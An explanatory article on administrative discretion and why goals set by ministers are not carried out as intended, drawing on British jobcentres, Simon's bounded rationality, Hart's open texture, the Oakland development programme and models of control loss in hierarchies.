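# Discretion in bureaucracies and why goals set at the top are not carried out as intended

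## What is administrative discretion, and what counts as a goal not being carried out?

Administrative discretion is the freedom that rules, orders and supervision leave public officials to choose among courses of action, including doing nothing. A police officer uses it when she lets a speeding driver go with a warning, and a tax inspector uses it when he chooses which returns to examine because he has time for only one in fifty. Governments act almost entirely through officials like these. After a minister announces a policy, thousands of other people have to turn it into payments, lessons or inspections, and what they deliver often differs from what the minister described.

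An executive goal is a result that the leaders of a government or agency have said they want. The implementation gap is the difference between what a policy's makers meant it to do and what officials deliver. Hill and Hupe (2002), in *Implementing Public Policy*, point out that identifying such a gap involves a value judgement, because it requires choosing whose expectations to measure against, and scholars disagree about whether the leaders' expectations should be the standard. Policies also rarely fail completely. Hudson, Hunter and Peckham (2019), in *Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap*, follow the political scientist Allan McConnell in treating outright failure as the extreme end of a spectrum, since even the notorious fiascos had some modest successes.

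For a long time students of government gave the gap little thought. They assumed that politicians decide and administrators carry out the decisions as neutral, technical work. Woodrow Wilson, then an academic and later US president, wrote in 1887 that administration "lies outside the proper sphere of politics", in an essay excerpted in Ballotpedia's *"The Study of Administration" by Woodrow Wilson (1887)*. This view came into question after the US federal government launched large social reforms in the 1960s, the War on Poverty and the Great Society, and many of their programmes achieved much less than their sponsors had promised. Researchers looked for the reason in the offices that ran them. Dunlop (2020), in *Implementation Failures as Learning Pathologies*, counts among the first of these studies Martha Derthick's of 1972 and Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* of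 1973, which followed a federal economic development programme to Oakland, California. In 1975 Erwin Hargrove called implementation the "missing link" in the study of policy. Michael Hill answered Pressman and Wildavsky's complaint that there was no literature by citing Molière's gentleman, who discovers that he has been talking prose for forty years. Sociologists had been studying how officials apply their instructions since at least the 1940s, so part of what was new was the word "implementation".

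The literature on front-line officials is now large but geographically uneven. *Street-Level bureaucracy in public administration* (Chang and Brewer, 2022) reviewed 214 articles published between 1980 and 2019. Discretion made up about half of the outcomes these articles examined. Of the country samples, 42% came from the United States and a third from Europe, while under 5% came from Asia and almost none from Africa or South America. General statements about what officials do therefore rest mostly on studies of officials in the United States and north-west Europe.

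### A minister's order and the people it passes through

A minister might order the country's benefit offices to move claimants into work. The order would pass through a department, regional managers and an office supervisor before reaching a caseworker who has too many cases. Britain has nearly the same chain, which the National Audit Office, its public spending watchdog, describes in detail in *Supporting people to work through jobcentres* (2025).

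The minister chooses the goal and bargains with the finance ministry for money. In November 2024 the British government set out a long-term ambition of 80% employment, when the rate for people aged 16 to 64 was around 75%. The Department for Work and Pensions, which is below the minister, runs 646 jobcentres through seven regions and 37 districts. In the jobcentres, caseworkers called work coaches meet people who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for those who are out of work, unable to work or on low incomes.

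The department turns the goal into categories and timetables, which gives it considerable power. It sets the earnings threshold below which a claimant must search intensively for a job. Between 2021-22 and 2024-25 it raised that threshold for a single person from the equivalent of nine hours a week at the National Living Wage to 18, and estimated that this would put about 400,000 more people into the intensive group. It also told coaches to see claimants in this group every week for the first 13 weeks, for ten to twenty minutes, and after that to see half of them weekly and the rest fortnightly.

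The regional managers in the example have less discretion. They cannot change the goal or the categories, but they can move staff and decide which offices' figures to focus on. Staffing varies between districts. The British department funded its jobcentres for about 100 intensive cases per coach, but in September 2024 the district averages ranged from 67 to 123. It attributed regional shortages to local competition from other employers for the same recruits, so managers have limited freedom to even out staffing.

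An office supervisor mostly decides what to drop. From September 2023 the department let a jobcentre reduce its support if caseloads had passed 110 and looked likely to stay above that level for three months. The supervisor had to make the reductions in a fixed order, starting by shortening the first meeting from 50 minutes to 30. By November 2024, 57% of jobcentres had used this permission, including every one in London and Essex and none in Scotland. Markson (2025), in *MPs warn of DWP work coach 'complacency'*, reported that the department had since removed the choice by closing the scheme and making several of the reductions permanent for everybody. The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said this appeared to "fly in the face" of the policy of getting people into work.

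The caseworker has the least authority in the chain but makes the most decisions. She can advise a claimant on applications, refer him to a training scheme, pay for interview clothes or tools from a special fund, or reduce his benefit if he has not met its conditions (a sanction). She also decides what to leave out, because seeing a hundred claimants weekly for ten to twenty minutes each would take 17 to 33 hours, not counting writing notes or following up with employers. She is a street-level bureaucrat, a public worker who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over benefits, services or sanctions. The term comes from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), in which the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the shortcuts of such overburdened workers add up and can change a policy's direction.

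Work coaches are still overloaded. Andrew Western, answering for the department in UK Parliament's *Jobcentres* (2026), said there were 15,180 of them in October 2026. Asked for their average caseload, he replied that the department does not use this metric, although the auditors had published monthly averages from the department's own data the year before. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026) reports that a trade union has blamed understaffing for inappropriate sanctions and poor support. Unions have an interest in saying so, but the auditors' figures also show that in the first half of 2024-25 the department had 2,100 fewer coaches than it estimated it needed.

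### Freedom that rules grant and freedom that nobody can check

Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. In the benefits chain, everyone between the minister and the caseworker is both. A regional manager, for example, answers to the department and gives orders to the supervisor. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, explains that the relation is difficult because the agent knows more than the principal about what is going on and has her own interests, and the principal cannot watch everything she does. He still runs some risk even if he chooses his agents carefully, writes rules beforehand and inspects afterwards.

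Researchers who study front-line work often borrow their definition of discretion from the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote in 1969 that an official has discretion whenever the "effective limits" on her power leave her a choice. A rule that nobody can enforce is not an effective limit, so an official may have discretion that no legislator meant to give her.

Some of the caseworker's freedom comes from the rules. They let her decide whether a claimant needs money for a train fare, which nobody could sensibly settle in advance. Lawyers call this de jure discretion. Countries grant different amounts of it. Hupe notes that French officials more often fill in broad rules, while German laws tend to specify more of the detail. A strict rule doesn't remove discretion either. If the rules excuse a claimant who had a good reason for missing a meeting, somebody has to decide whether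 a late bus is a good reason.

Other freedom exists because supervisors cannot watch everything. A supervisor cannot sit in on every interview, so the caseworker can spend her ten minutes helping with an application or ticking boxes, and the file will look much the same. This is de facto discretion, the power to act without an officially recognized right to do so. The sociologist Jeffrey Prottas gave the condition for it in 1979: a person is under less pressure to comply when it is difficult or costly to find out how she behaves, and she knows it. Her knowledge matters because a caseworker who wrongly believes that her manager reads every file will behave as if he did.

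Disobedience is an act, whereas discretion is a freedom to act. The caseworker disobeys if she records a meeting that never took place, or if she tells her supervisor that she will not impose a sanction the rules require. The false record depends on nobody checking, so it falls within discretion in Davis's sense even though the rules forbid it, while the open refusal depends only on her willingness to take the consequences. But most of what officials do unobserved breaks no rule, such as choosing which of a claimant's six problems to raise first.

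A minister who confuses these will probably choose the wrong remedy. Stricter rules do little about interviews that no one observes, and disciplining staff achieves little if they were doing what they were permitted to do. Staff can also be unsure what they are permitted to do. The National Audit Office's October 2026 report, *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, recommended that the department give staff and managers clearer guidance on the limits within which they may try new ways of working.

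### Three failures that look the same from outside

Suppose that after a year, no more claimants are finding jobs than before. The benefit offices may have ignored the order, but the minister cannot conclude that from the figures alone.

Pressman and Wildavsky, quoted by Hill and Hupe, describe a policy as a hypothesis that if officials do X now, Y will follow later. In the example, X is a programme of regular meetings, advice and sanctions, and Y is more people in work. The minister's policy can fail in three ways. Officials may not do X, they may do X faithfully without Y following, or nobody may have said clearly enough what X and Y were.

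Hill and Hupe separate outputs, which are what officials produce, from outcomes, which are what then happens in the world, and they complain that people regularly confuse the two. A politician who demands more police on the street, for example, tends to assume that less crime will follow. To find out whether offices followed the minister's order, we have to look at outputs, such as whether the meetings took place, how long they lasted, and whether anyone got a referral. Even missed meetings need not mean defiance, because an office that is short of a tenth of its caseworkers will miss meetings however loyal its staff.

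Whether the policy works is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison with people who did not receive it. The British department ran such comparisons on an older benefit, Jobseeker's Allowance. In a 2013 trial, claimants who met a coach every week spent on average 2.6 fewer days on the benefit than those who came fortnightly. A 2015 trial, confined to the first 13 weeks of a claim, found that weekly meetings significantly increased time in employment. If the effect is as small as in the 2013 trial, though, an office could carry out the weekly timetable perfectly and make little noticeable difference. Nobody had repeated these trials on Universal Credit claimants when the department designed their timetable.

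Jobcentre results show how hard it is to separate a failure to carry out a goal from other causes. Among claimants in the intensive group, the share moving into work each month fell from 9.7% in 2021-22 to 8.2% in 2023-24. Jobcentres were short of coaches for much of that time and more than half eventually reduced their support, which suggests that part of the intended service never reached people. But the department's own analysis pointed to a weak economy and a growing number of claimants who had been in the group for a year or more, neither of which is a failure to follow orders. Lewis and Mildon (2025), in *Reducing policy failure means addressing policy implementation*, list the usual causes of failure as bad policy, bad implementation or bad luck, and all three could have contributed here. Differences between districts are also hard to interpret. Birmingham and Solihull moved 5.5% of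 these claimants into work in an average month and Northern Scotland 10.8%, but a diligent office in a poor labour market can easily score below a slack office in a good one.

An order can also be so vague that no one can tell whether it has been followed. "Move claimants into work" does not specify which claimants, what sort of work or for how long. One caseworker might concentrate on the people who are nearly ready and hurry them into any available job. Another might spend months helping a man with a bad back and no qualifications. Both could truthfully say they were carrying out the minister's instruction, and the minister could not show that either was wrong. As Pressman and Wildavsky put it, implementation cannot succeed or fail without a goal to judge it against.

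Setting a numerical goal does not necessarily solve this problem. The 80% ambition is precise, but it applies to the whole economy, so no supervisor in a single jobcentre could be said to have met or missed it. At a more local level, the department's main measure has been the monthly share of claimants who have earnings after a month without any, and the National Audit Office found that neither this nor the other key indicators had a target. A jobcentre's rate could therefore fall for two years without the jobcentre breaching any instruction it had received.

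## Why can an executive not settle every decision in advance?

The minister could try to close these gaps with a longer order that defined a job, ranked the claimants and told caseworkers what to do about a late bus. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, gave the best-known explanation of why nobody can finish writing such an order.

Simon (1997), in *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, argued that deciding, like doing, goes on throughout an organisation. He complained that writers on administration discussed how to get things done but neglected how people choose what to do, and seemed to think that deciding was over once the leaders had fixed a general policy. A major doesn't fire the machine gun, but he influences the battle by deciding where the gunner stands and what his objective is. Likewise, everybody above the front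 line can affect the result only by influencing the decisions of the people who do the work.

### What goes into a decision

A decision premise is a fact or value that a person takes as given when making a decision. Suppose a caseworker sends a claimant on a forklift-driving course. One of her value premises might be that a lasting job is better than a quick one. Her factual premises might be that a nearby warehouse is hiring and that the man's back can stand the work. Most of these premises came from other people. The department supplied some, an employer supplied another, and the claimant told her about his back. Simon compared this way of putting a decision together to manufacturing, where specialists make the components and somebody assembles them at the end.

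Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes Simon's remark that reason "goes to work only after it has been supplied with" premises. A caseworker therefore can't reason her way to a decision while she lacks a premise it needs. If her superiors have not provided one, she will use her own.

Simon illustrates how means serve ends with a man who contracts his leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to reach a mailbox, and goes to the mailbox to send a letter. An organisation divides a chain like this among its members, so the means one level chooses becomes the end the level below has to pursue. It might divide the order to move claimants into work as follows.

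| Level | End it receives | Choices still open |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | More people in employment | Whether to act through benefit offices, childcare or subsidies to employers; how much to spend |
| Department | Move claimants into work | Which claimants come first; whether temporary work counts; how often to meet people |
| Regional manager | Hold the meetings on the department's timetable | Whether scarce staff go to the busiest offices or to those with the worst results |
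| Office supervisor | Hold this office's meetings with the staff available | Who takes the difficult cases; what to cancel when two caseworkers are ill |
| Caseworker | Use each meeting to bring a claimant nearer to work | What to ask first; whether to press him to take any job; whether to believe an excuse |

If the department never settles whether temporary work counts, the caseworker will settle it the first time somebody is offered three weeks of work in a warehouse, and she may not notice that she has made policy. Simon's example is a city recreation department that wants to improve children's health, fill their leisure time and prevent delinquency. If its administrator spends most of the budget on athletics for teenage boys, he has ranked those aims, even if he never asks which matters most.

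### Limits of knowledge and attention

An executive who could foresee every case could supply every premise. Much of economics assumes roughly such a decision-maker, who knows all the options and their consequences and picks the best. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon called this the theory of "omniscient rationality". His alternative, bounded rationality, is the thesis that people mean to choose well but have limited knowledge, attention and ability to compute.

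Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes the three shortcomings on which Simon based the thesis. People know only fragments of what will follow from a choice. They can't fully anticipate how much they will like or dislike a result they haven't experienced. And they think of very few of the possible actions. A department that designs a timetable of weekly meetings has all three problems. It doesn't know how many jobs the meetings will produce, it can't be sure how the minister will feel about the first newspaper story on a sanctioned widower, and it has probably never thought of most of the alternatives.

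Even with perfect information about its claimants, the department would not have time to decide every case in advance. If twenty yes-or-no facts bear on what a caseworker should do, such as whether the claimant has a car, a small child or a criminal record, they can combine in 2^20 ways, or just over a million. An official who spent one minute on each combination would need more than 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Rule-writers make the job possible by ignoring most of the facts, but their rules then give the same treatment to some people they would have wanted to treat differently if they had met them.

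Other facts are not available when the executive writes the order. Simon noted that many relevant facts change quickly, and that often only front-line staff can find them out, when they make a decision. The warehouse may have stopped hiring yesterday. The caseworker could report everything upward and wait for an answer, but if each of Britain's 15,180 work coaches referred one question a day to the minister, the minister would need 253 hours a day to answer them at a minute each. Better technology does not obviously help. Simon observed in 1997 that computers let a person send far more information around an organisation but did not give people more time to read it.

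People cope with these limits by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A caseworker looking for a training course will probably stop at the first one that starts soon and that the claimant can reach by bus. According to Simon's lecture, a decision-maker can satisfice by finding either the best answer to a simplified version of the problem or a good enough answer to a more realistic version. Satisficing also explains why two conscientious caseworkers can obey the same order but do different things. They may look through the options in a different sequence or set different standards for what is good enough.

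Simon acknowledged that much economic data cannot distinguish satisficers from maximisers, since under either theory customers would tend to buy less of something when its price rises. He thought the case for bounded rationality was much stronger where people decide under uncertainty or where competition is imperfect, and both conditions are normal in government. He also had offices in mind from the start. *Bounded rationality, enactive problem solving, and the neuroscience of social interaction* (2023) points out that *Administrative Behavior* drew on public administration and industrial organisations. Many later experiments on rationality used bets and lotteries instead. The argument against settling every decision in advance requires only that nobody can foresee every case. It does not depend on whether a particular official satisfices, which somebody would have to find out by watching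 her work.

### General words and unforeseen cases

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about language. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture. Adding definitions reduces it but can't eliminate it, because definitions also consist of general words that somebody has to interpret.

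The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that all language has an open texture, and in *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton asks whether law has one that goes beyond the language of its rules. Hart's chapter gives a reason to think it does. He wrote that we have to make fresh choices when we apply rules "because we are men, not gods". In his account, we are ignorant of future facts, and partly as a result our aims are indeterminate. For example, the people who banned vehicles from a park may have no view about a child's electric toy car, because they decided to give up cars for the sake of peace and quiet but never weighed quiet against children's games.

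A minister may never have considered some of the cases an order has to cover, which is a more serious difficulty than vague wording. Suppose a claimant starts delivering takeaways on a bicycle and earns £40 a week, and the caseworker wants to know whether he has moved into work. If she could telephone the minister to ask what the order meant, she might find that the minister had never thought about such a case and so had no intention for her to carry out. The minister could decide on the spot, but that would be a new decision.

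Officials can avoid such choices by fixing the meaning of a word once and applying it in every case. Hart accepted that this makes results more predictable, though he said it settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark", so officials must include cases that the rule's makers would have wanted to leave out. A department that stopped the benefit of anyone who missed two meetings, without exceptions, would know exactly what its caseworkers would do, but it would also stop the benefit of claimants who missed meetings because they were in hospital.

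Hart thought that some rules leave more open than others. A legislature can forbid killing in advance, because few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and it can fix which side of the road people drive on, because the important thing is to have a clear rule. It can't do the same for a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, so it sets a vague standard and lets an administrative body fill in the details for each industry. The minister is in much the same position. Offices have almost nothing to interpret in an order that fixes a benefit's weekly amount and payment day, but they have to work out nearly all of what an order to find people "suitable" work requires.

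The Harvard legal scholar Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked about local patriots who want to put a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule was not meant to keep out war memorials. Schauer (2008) writes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller used the example to insist that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. That seems too strong for everyday administration, since caseworkers handle many claims in which nobody doubts what the words require. But the example does show that a clear word can lead to a result no one wanted, and an official then has to choose between the rule's wording and its purpose.

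### Whose premises people use

A premise set from above affects a decision only if the subordinate uses it. Simon said that a person accepts authority when she lets a superior's decision guide her without examining its merits. She will do this only within what he called a zone of acceptance, an idea he took from the telephone executive Chester Barnard. A caseworker will probably fill in a new form without asking why, but she may balk at imposing a penalty on a man whose wife died last week. The size of the zone depends on the sanctions behind an order, which for Simon included habit, leadership and a sense of common purpose as well as punishment. The zone also tends to be smaller when the people giving an order and the people carrying it out have conflicting interests. A minister who keeps adding detail may therefore end up issuing instructions that staff understand but don't follow.

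People take premises from their colleagues too. Simon used the word identification for the habit of judging options by their consequences for one's own group, and he thought organisations could not do without it. A health officer can concentrate on disease because she does not have to weigh it against every other human concern. If a fire chief were free to decide that parks mattered more than fire engines, nobody could hold him responsible for putting out fires.

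People often identify with a group smaller than the whole organisation. An office supervisor who identifies with her own jobcentre may refuse to lend two caseworkers to an overloaded one across town, and sincerely believe that she is serving the minister's goal. This bias can arise without anyone being lazy or hostile. Simon blamed it for much of the wrangling between government bureaus, and he wanted a central budget office because department heads can't fairly balance their own needs against those of others. He thought the bias did more harm the higher up it occurred.

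Information also changes as it goes up the hierarchy. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon used the term uncertainty absorption for what happens when people draw inferences from evidence and pass on only the inferences. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes their explanation that the recipient can hardly judge whether the message is correct, and has to rely on her confidence in the source and her knowledge of its biases. In the benefits office, a caseworker listens to a hesitant man for ten minutes and records him as ready for work. Her supervisor counts the entries, the region turns the counts into a percentage, and the minister reads that 60% of claimants are ready. Nobody has lied, but the figure leaves out the caseworker's doubts, and the minister will treat it as fact in the next order.

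Careful review doesn't necessarily restore the doubts lost when reports are condensed. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that a full intelligence estimate passed through eight or more stations, and a knowledgeable group was supposed to examine it at each. The September 1962 estimate on Cuba went through all of them and still judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles on the island. American aircraft photographed the missile sites the following month. An article from the Hoover Institution describes such estimates as the pooled judgements of agencies across the government, which made them authoritative but gave readers conclusions with little of the raw material. One wrong forecast can't prove that condensing caused the mistake, because the original reports may have pointed the same way.

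Machines can also absorb uncertainty. Drawing on 182 interviews in the finance industry, Hansen and Borch found that firms used machine-learning models to reduce masses of market data to predictions. Even experts could not fully explain how some of these models produced their predictions, so the firms became somewhat less uncertain about the market but had new uncertainty about the models.

### Organisation as a remedy

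Simon wrote, in a passage that Simonsen quotes, that if human rationality had no limits, administrative theory would consist of one instruction: choose the best alternative available. The limits depend partly on the surroundings in which a person decides, and an organisation can change those, so Simon did not conclude that large organisations were hopeless. For example, ten people who build a boat together, each following their own plan, will probably produce something unseaworthy. They would do better if they all followed one design, even a mediocre one.

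If a new caseworker knows nothing about back injuries, her office could give her a short list of questions to ask, a specialist to telephone, and a week's training on which local jobs involve heavy lifting. Each gives her a premise she would otherwise have to guess. A routine also settles a recurring question once, which leaves her more attention for the unusual parts of a case and lets other people plan around her. Simon considered training especially important because it works "from the inside out". It can give people facts, approved solutions and values before a case comes up, so their superiors have less need to check the result. The US Forest Service became the classic example of an agency that prepared its scattered staff this way.

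Simon thought that an executive's decisions usually mattered most for their cumulative effect on how subordinates handled later cases. A minister who reverses one sanction after a bad newspaper story may teach thousands of caseworkers to avoid sanctioning claimants, or at least those who might talk to journalists. Written guidance is less reliable. Simon suggested that most bulletins from headquarters never change what staff do.

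He had no general formula for the right design. In his 1946 article *The Proverbs of Administration*, he criticised the textbook principles of his day as too ambiguous to use. The principle that specialisation increases efficiency, for example, amounts to advice to use whatever kind of specialisation increases efficiency. A benefits agency could specialise by neighbourhood or by type of claimant, and the principle does not help it choose.

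Some later writers think Simon was still too optimistic. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) argues that his confidence in organisational rationality is misplaced, given how often organisations are known to fail. *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* argues that he set aside habit and emotion, which earlier pragmatist thinkers had emphasised. A caseworker who has been threatened by a claimant may ask everyone fewer questions for months, and it would be odd to describe this as a change in her premises. Simon's theory also has an internal difficulty. Organisation helps only if it supplies good premises, and uncertainty absorption makes it hard for headquarters to judge whether it does.

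### Facts and values that do not come apart

Simon knew that problems don't come with facts and values already separated, though he is sometimes read as proposing that politicians supply all the values and officials only the facts. Police departments, for example, treat catching criminals partly as an end in itself and partly as a means of protecting the public. Simon also admitted, in another passage that Simonsen quotes, that arranging decisions as a chain of means and ends does not successfully separate fact from value. He preferred to have the decision-maker list the alternatives, work out the consequences of each, and then rank the sets of consequences.

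Separating facts from values helps to show where a decision depends on values, but someone still has to rank those values. In Simon's example of a new city street, an engineer can estimate how each route would affect traffic speed, safety, property values and cost, but she cannot measure how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one accident. Descriptions that seem factual can require the same kind of judgment. A caseworker who classifies a man with a bad back as "ready for work" has accepted some risk of injury in return for some chance of a wage. If Hart is right, her superiors may have no settled view of that trade-off until such a case arises. The value premises they give her are then incomplete for the same reason as the factual ones, and she has to complete both.

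The hierarchy of ends may also lack a single goal at the top. Simon discussed the Work Projects Administration, which gave relief to unemployed Americans in the 1930s and 1940s by employing them on public works. If relief and construction conflicted, he wrote, the agency would have to stop treating them as ends and weigh them as means to something more general. That is good advice when the leaders agree on the more general aim. If they disagree, and have perhaps chosen vague wording for that reason, their subordinates can't deduce from it how to weigh relief against construction.

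C. R. Davis (1996) objected in *The Administrative Rational Model and Public Organization Theory* that the basic concerns of Simon's model are opposed to the political and moral criteria that democratic politics requires. That is harsh, given how much Simon cared about legislative control of administrators. But he wanted the legislature to set policy and leave officials enough discretion for technical matters that laymen could not judge, and that works only if someone can tell which matters are technical. Expertise cannot settle whether a caseworker should spend a free hour on the claimants closest to finding work or on the one furthest from it, and quite possibly no minister or legislator has considered the question.

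## How does a goal change between the executive and the front line?

Leaders sometimes achieve little of a goal even when they have stated it fairly clearly, funded it and faced hardly any opposition. The best-known example is the Oakland programme that Pressman and Wildavsky studied in *Implementation*.

### The hangar in Oakland

In 1965 the US Congress set aside money for public works to bring jobs to places with high unemployment. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), part of the Department of Commerce, concentrated on Oakland. In 1966 it had about $23 million to spend there and announced 3,000 jobs meant for the long-term unemployed, most of them from racial minorities. In the main project, the Port of Oakland, a local public body, would use EDA money to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways, a private airline. In return, the airline would hire and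 help train local unemployed people. A newspaper drawing from April 1966, now held by the Oakland Museum of California, shows a $10.6 million "superhangar" with room for the largest jet then being built.

By the end of 1971 the agency had spent roughly $10 million and created perhaps 100 jobs, about 3% of the number it had promised. Few of those jobs went to the people it wanted to help. Nobody signed the contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971, five years after the announcement.

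*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) quotes Pressman and Wildavsky's conclusion that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Many people had to give their approval and then keep agreeing as circumstances changed. The training plan, for example, needed the consent of the airline, the EDA, units in two other federal departments and a state employment department. They reviewed and negotiated it for nearly two years, until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it in 1968. Without training, few of the long-term unemployed could qualify for skilled maintenance work.

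The hangar stalled in a similar way. In 1968 the port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked the EDA to pay the difference. Nobody built anything while the agency used the request to press for firmer hiring commitments, and in early 1969 the agency refused the money.

Some of this looks more like conflict than the word "prosaic" suggests. The agency wanted jobs for the unemployed, while the airline wanted a hangar. The airline had rejected any contract that would let the agency reclaim its money if hiring fell short, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1969 it replaced that plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. Each renegotiation gave the airline another chance to cut back the part of the goal it cared about least. More generally, Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, criticize people who treat implementation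 as whatever remains to be done once the objectives are set. They argue that such people pay too little attention to ambiguity and conflict, and so can only partly explain disappointing results. O'Toole also notes that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterwards, so the Oakland case cannot test it.

### Seventy clearances

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in the Oakland programme, where participants had to reach an agreement before the programme could continue. Most decision points required several participants to consent separately, and the programme needed 70 of these consents, or clearances, in total.

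Suppose each clearance succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that all 70 succeed is then *p*^70. If *p* is 0.99, the programme has a 49% chance. If *p* is 0.95, it has a 3% chance, even though each participant is still very likely to say yes. *Can Implementation Work?* quotes Pressman and Wildavsky's conclusion: "The remarkable thing is that new programs work at all."

But many federal programmes do at least spend their money and open their offices, so the calculation must leave something out. Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials who are refused usually try again. If each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, two independent attempts both fail only once in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1), so the chance of getting that clearance rises to 0.99 with two attempts and 0.999 with three. The table shows the resulting chance of obtaining all 70 clearances.

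| Chance that a single attempt succeeds | One attempt at each clearance | Up to two attempts | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Bowen suggested other tactics too. An official can bundle clearances, for instance by getting seven people to approve a single package at one meeting. If ten such packages replace the 70 clearances and each has a 0.95 chance of approval, the programme's chance of full approval rises from 3% to 60%. She can also start a bandwagon, because people are more willing to agree to something that others have already accepted. If the first ten participants each have a 0.95 chance of agreeing, and their consent raises everybody else's chance to 0.995, the programme's chance is 44%. Or she can cut the policy down so that it needs fewer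 approvals, though this changes the goal.

Retrying helps only if the second attempt has a real chance. Suppose that one attempt in ten meets a refusal and that half of those refusals are final. Retrying then cannot raise the chance of any one clearance above 0.95, and the programme's chance of getting all seventy is back at 3%. The veto of Oakland's training plan seems to have been final. Persistence also saves little time, because most of the delay comes from seeking clearances one after another. Seventy clearances that take a month each would last nearly six years even if everyone agreed on the first request. At a success rate of 0.9, retries would add only about eight months. An official worried about delay would do better to seek several approvals at the same time.

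All these figures depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the range that Pressman and Wildavsky used, and concluded that their model fits only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, which a model of independent clearances rules out. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, found that policy-makers still commonly believed that more links make the intended result less likely, but that researchers had hardly investigated the idea since Bowen's critique. The arithmetic does show that the outcome of a long chain is sensitive to the probability at each step. A 95% chance per clearance makes failure almost certain, while a 99% chance gives nearly even odds, and nobody in Oakland could have said which figure was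 typical.

### Orders that arrive altered

Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic is about whether a programme gets through at all, but an order can also get through every level and arrive changed. Economists use the term "control loss" for the way an instruction weakens as it passes through the levels of an organisation. The economist Gordon Tullock compared it to children whispering a message down a line. Econlib quotes his claim that the error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also grows with the complexity of the message. Anthony Downs, another economist, proposed a "Law of Diminishing Control": the larger an organisation becomes, the less control those at the top have over what it does.

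There is some experimental evidence that messages change as they pass from person to person. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reproduce an account of the results. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had copied it in turn. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

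In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) modelled the idea by defining control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If this fraction is *a* at every level, then *a*^*k* of the original intention survives *k* handovers. With *a* at 0.9 and six handovers, about 53% reaches the bottom. In this example, every programme keeps only about half of what the executive wanted, whereas in Pressman and Wildavsky's model, where a programme either goes ahead or stops, 53% would be its chance of going ahead. Williamson thought that some loss would occur even if everyone shared the executive's aims, and that it would be worse if they did not.

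He used the model to explain why firms do not grow forever. Suppose each manager supervises five people. An extra level then multiplies the workforce and the wage bill by five, but multiplies useful work by only 4.5, because a tenth of the intention is lost. If wages start at 60% of the value of the work, they exceed that value after five extra levels. A government department has no profits to watch, so it can grow past this point without noticing.

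Removing levels of management does not always help, because each remaining manager has more subordinates and less time to explain things to each of them. An order to a hundred workers is handed down twice if every manager supervises ten people, and three times if every manager supervises five. If 85% of the order survives a hurried handover and 90% survives a careful one, 72% reaches the workers in the flat organisation and 73% in the tall one.

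Reports going up the chain also lose content, through uncertainty absorption among other things, and an executive with poor information will give poor orders. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated this loop for one superior and one perfectly honest subordinate. Each message became slightly garbled, and the superior used the answers to decide what to ask next. In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, control held up for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently. It also collapsed in the other two when they were run for longer. They infer that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but the result depends on how fast they assume answers deteriorate. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control did not collapse. It collapsed only after they made the answers deteriorate faster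 than the questions. They cite experiments by Bartlett and others to support this change, but none of those experiments measured how fast answers deteriorate in an office.

### When errors cancel

Williamson's multiplication assumes that an order consists of separate items, each of which is lost for good once somebody drops it. Errors in a quantity, however, can partly cancel. Suppose a department wants meetings with claimants to last 15 minutes, and at each of six handovers somebody raises or lowers the figure by a minute, with equal probability. The typical error at the bottom is then about 2.4 minutes (the square root of six) instead of six. Across hundreds of offices that err independently, the average stays close to 15. But if every manager takes a minute off because she is short of staff, nothing cancels, and all the offices hold nine-minute meetings. A small pressure that everyone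 feels is therefore a bigger threat to an executive's goal than large mistakes that people make at random.

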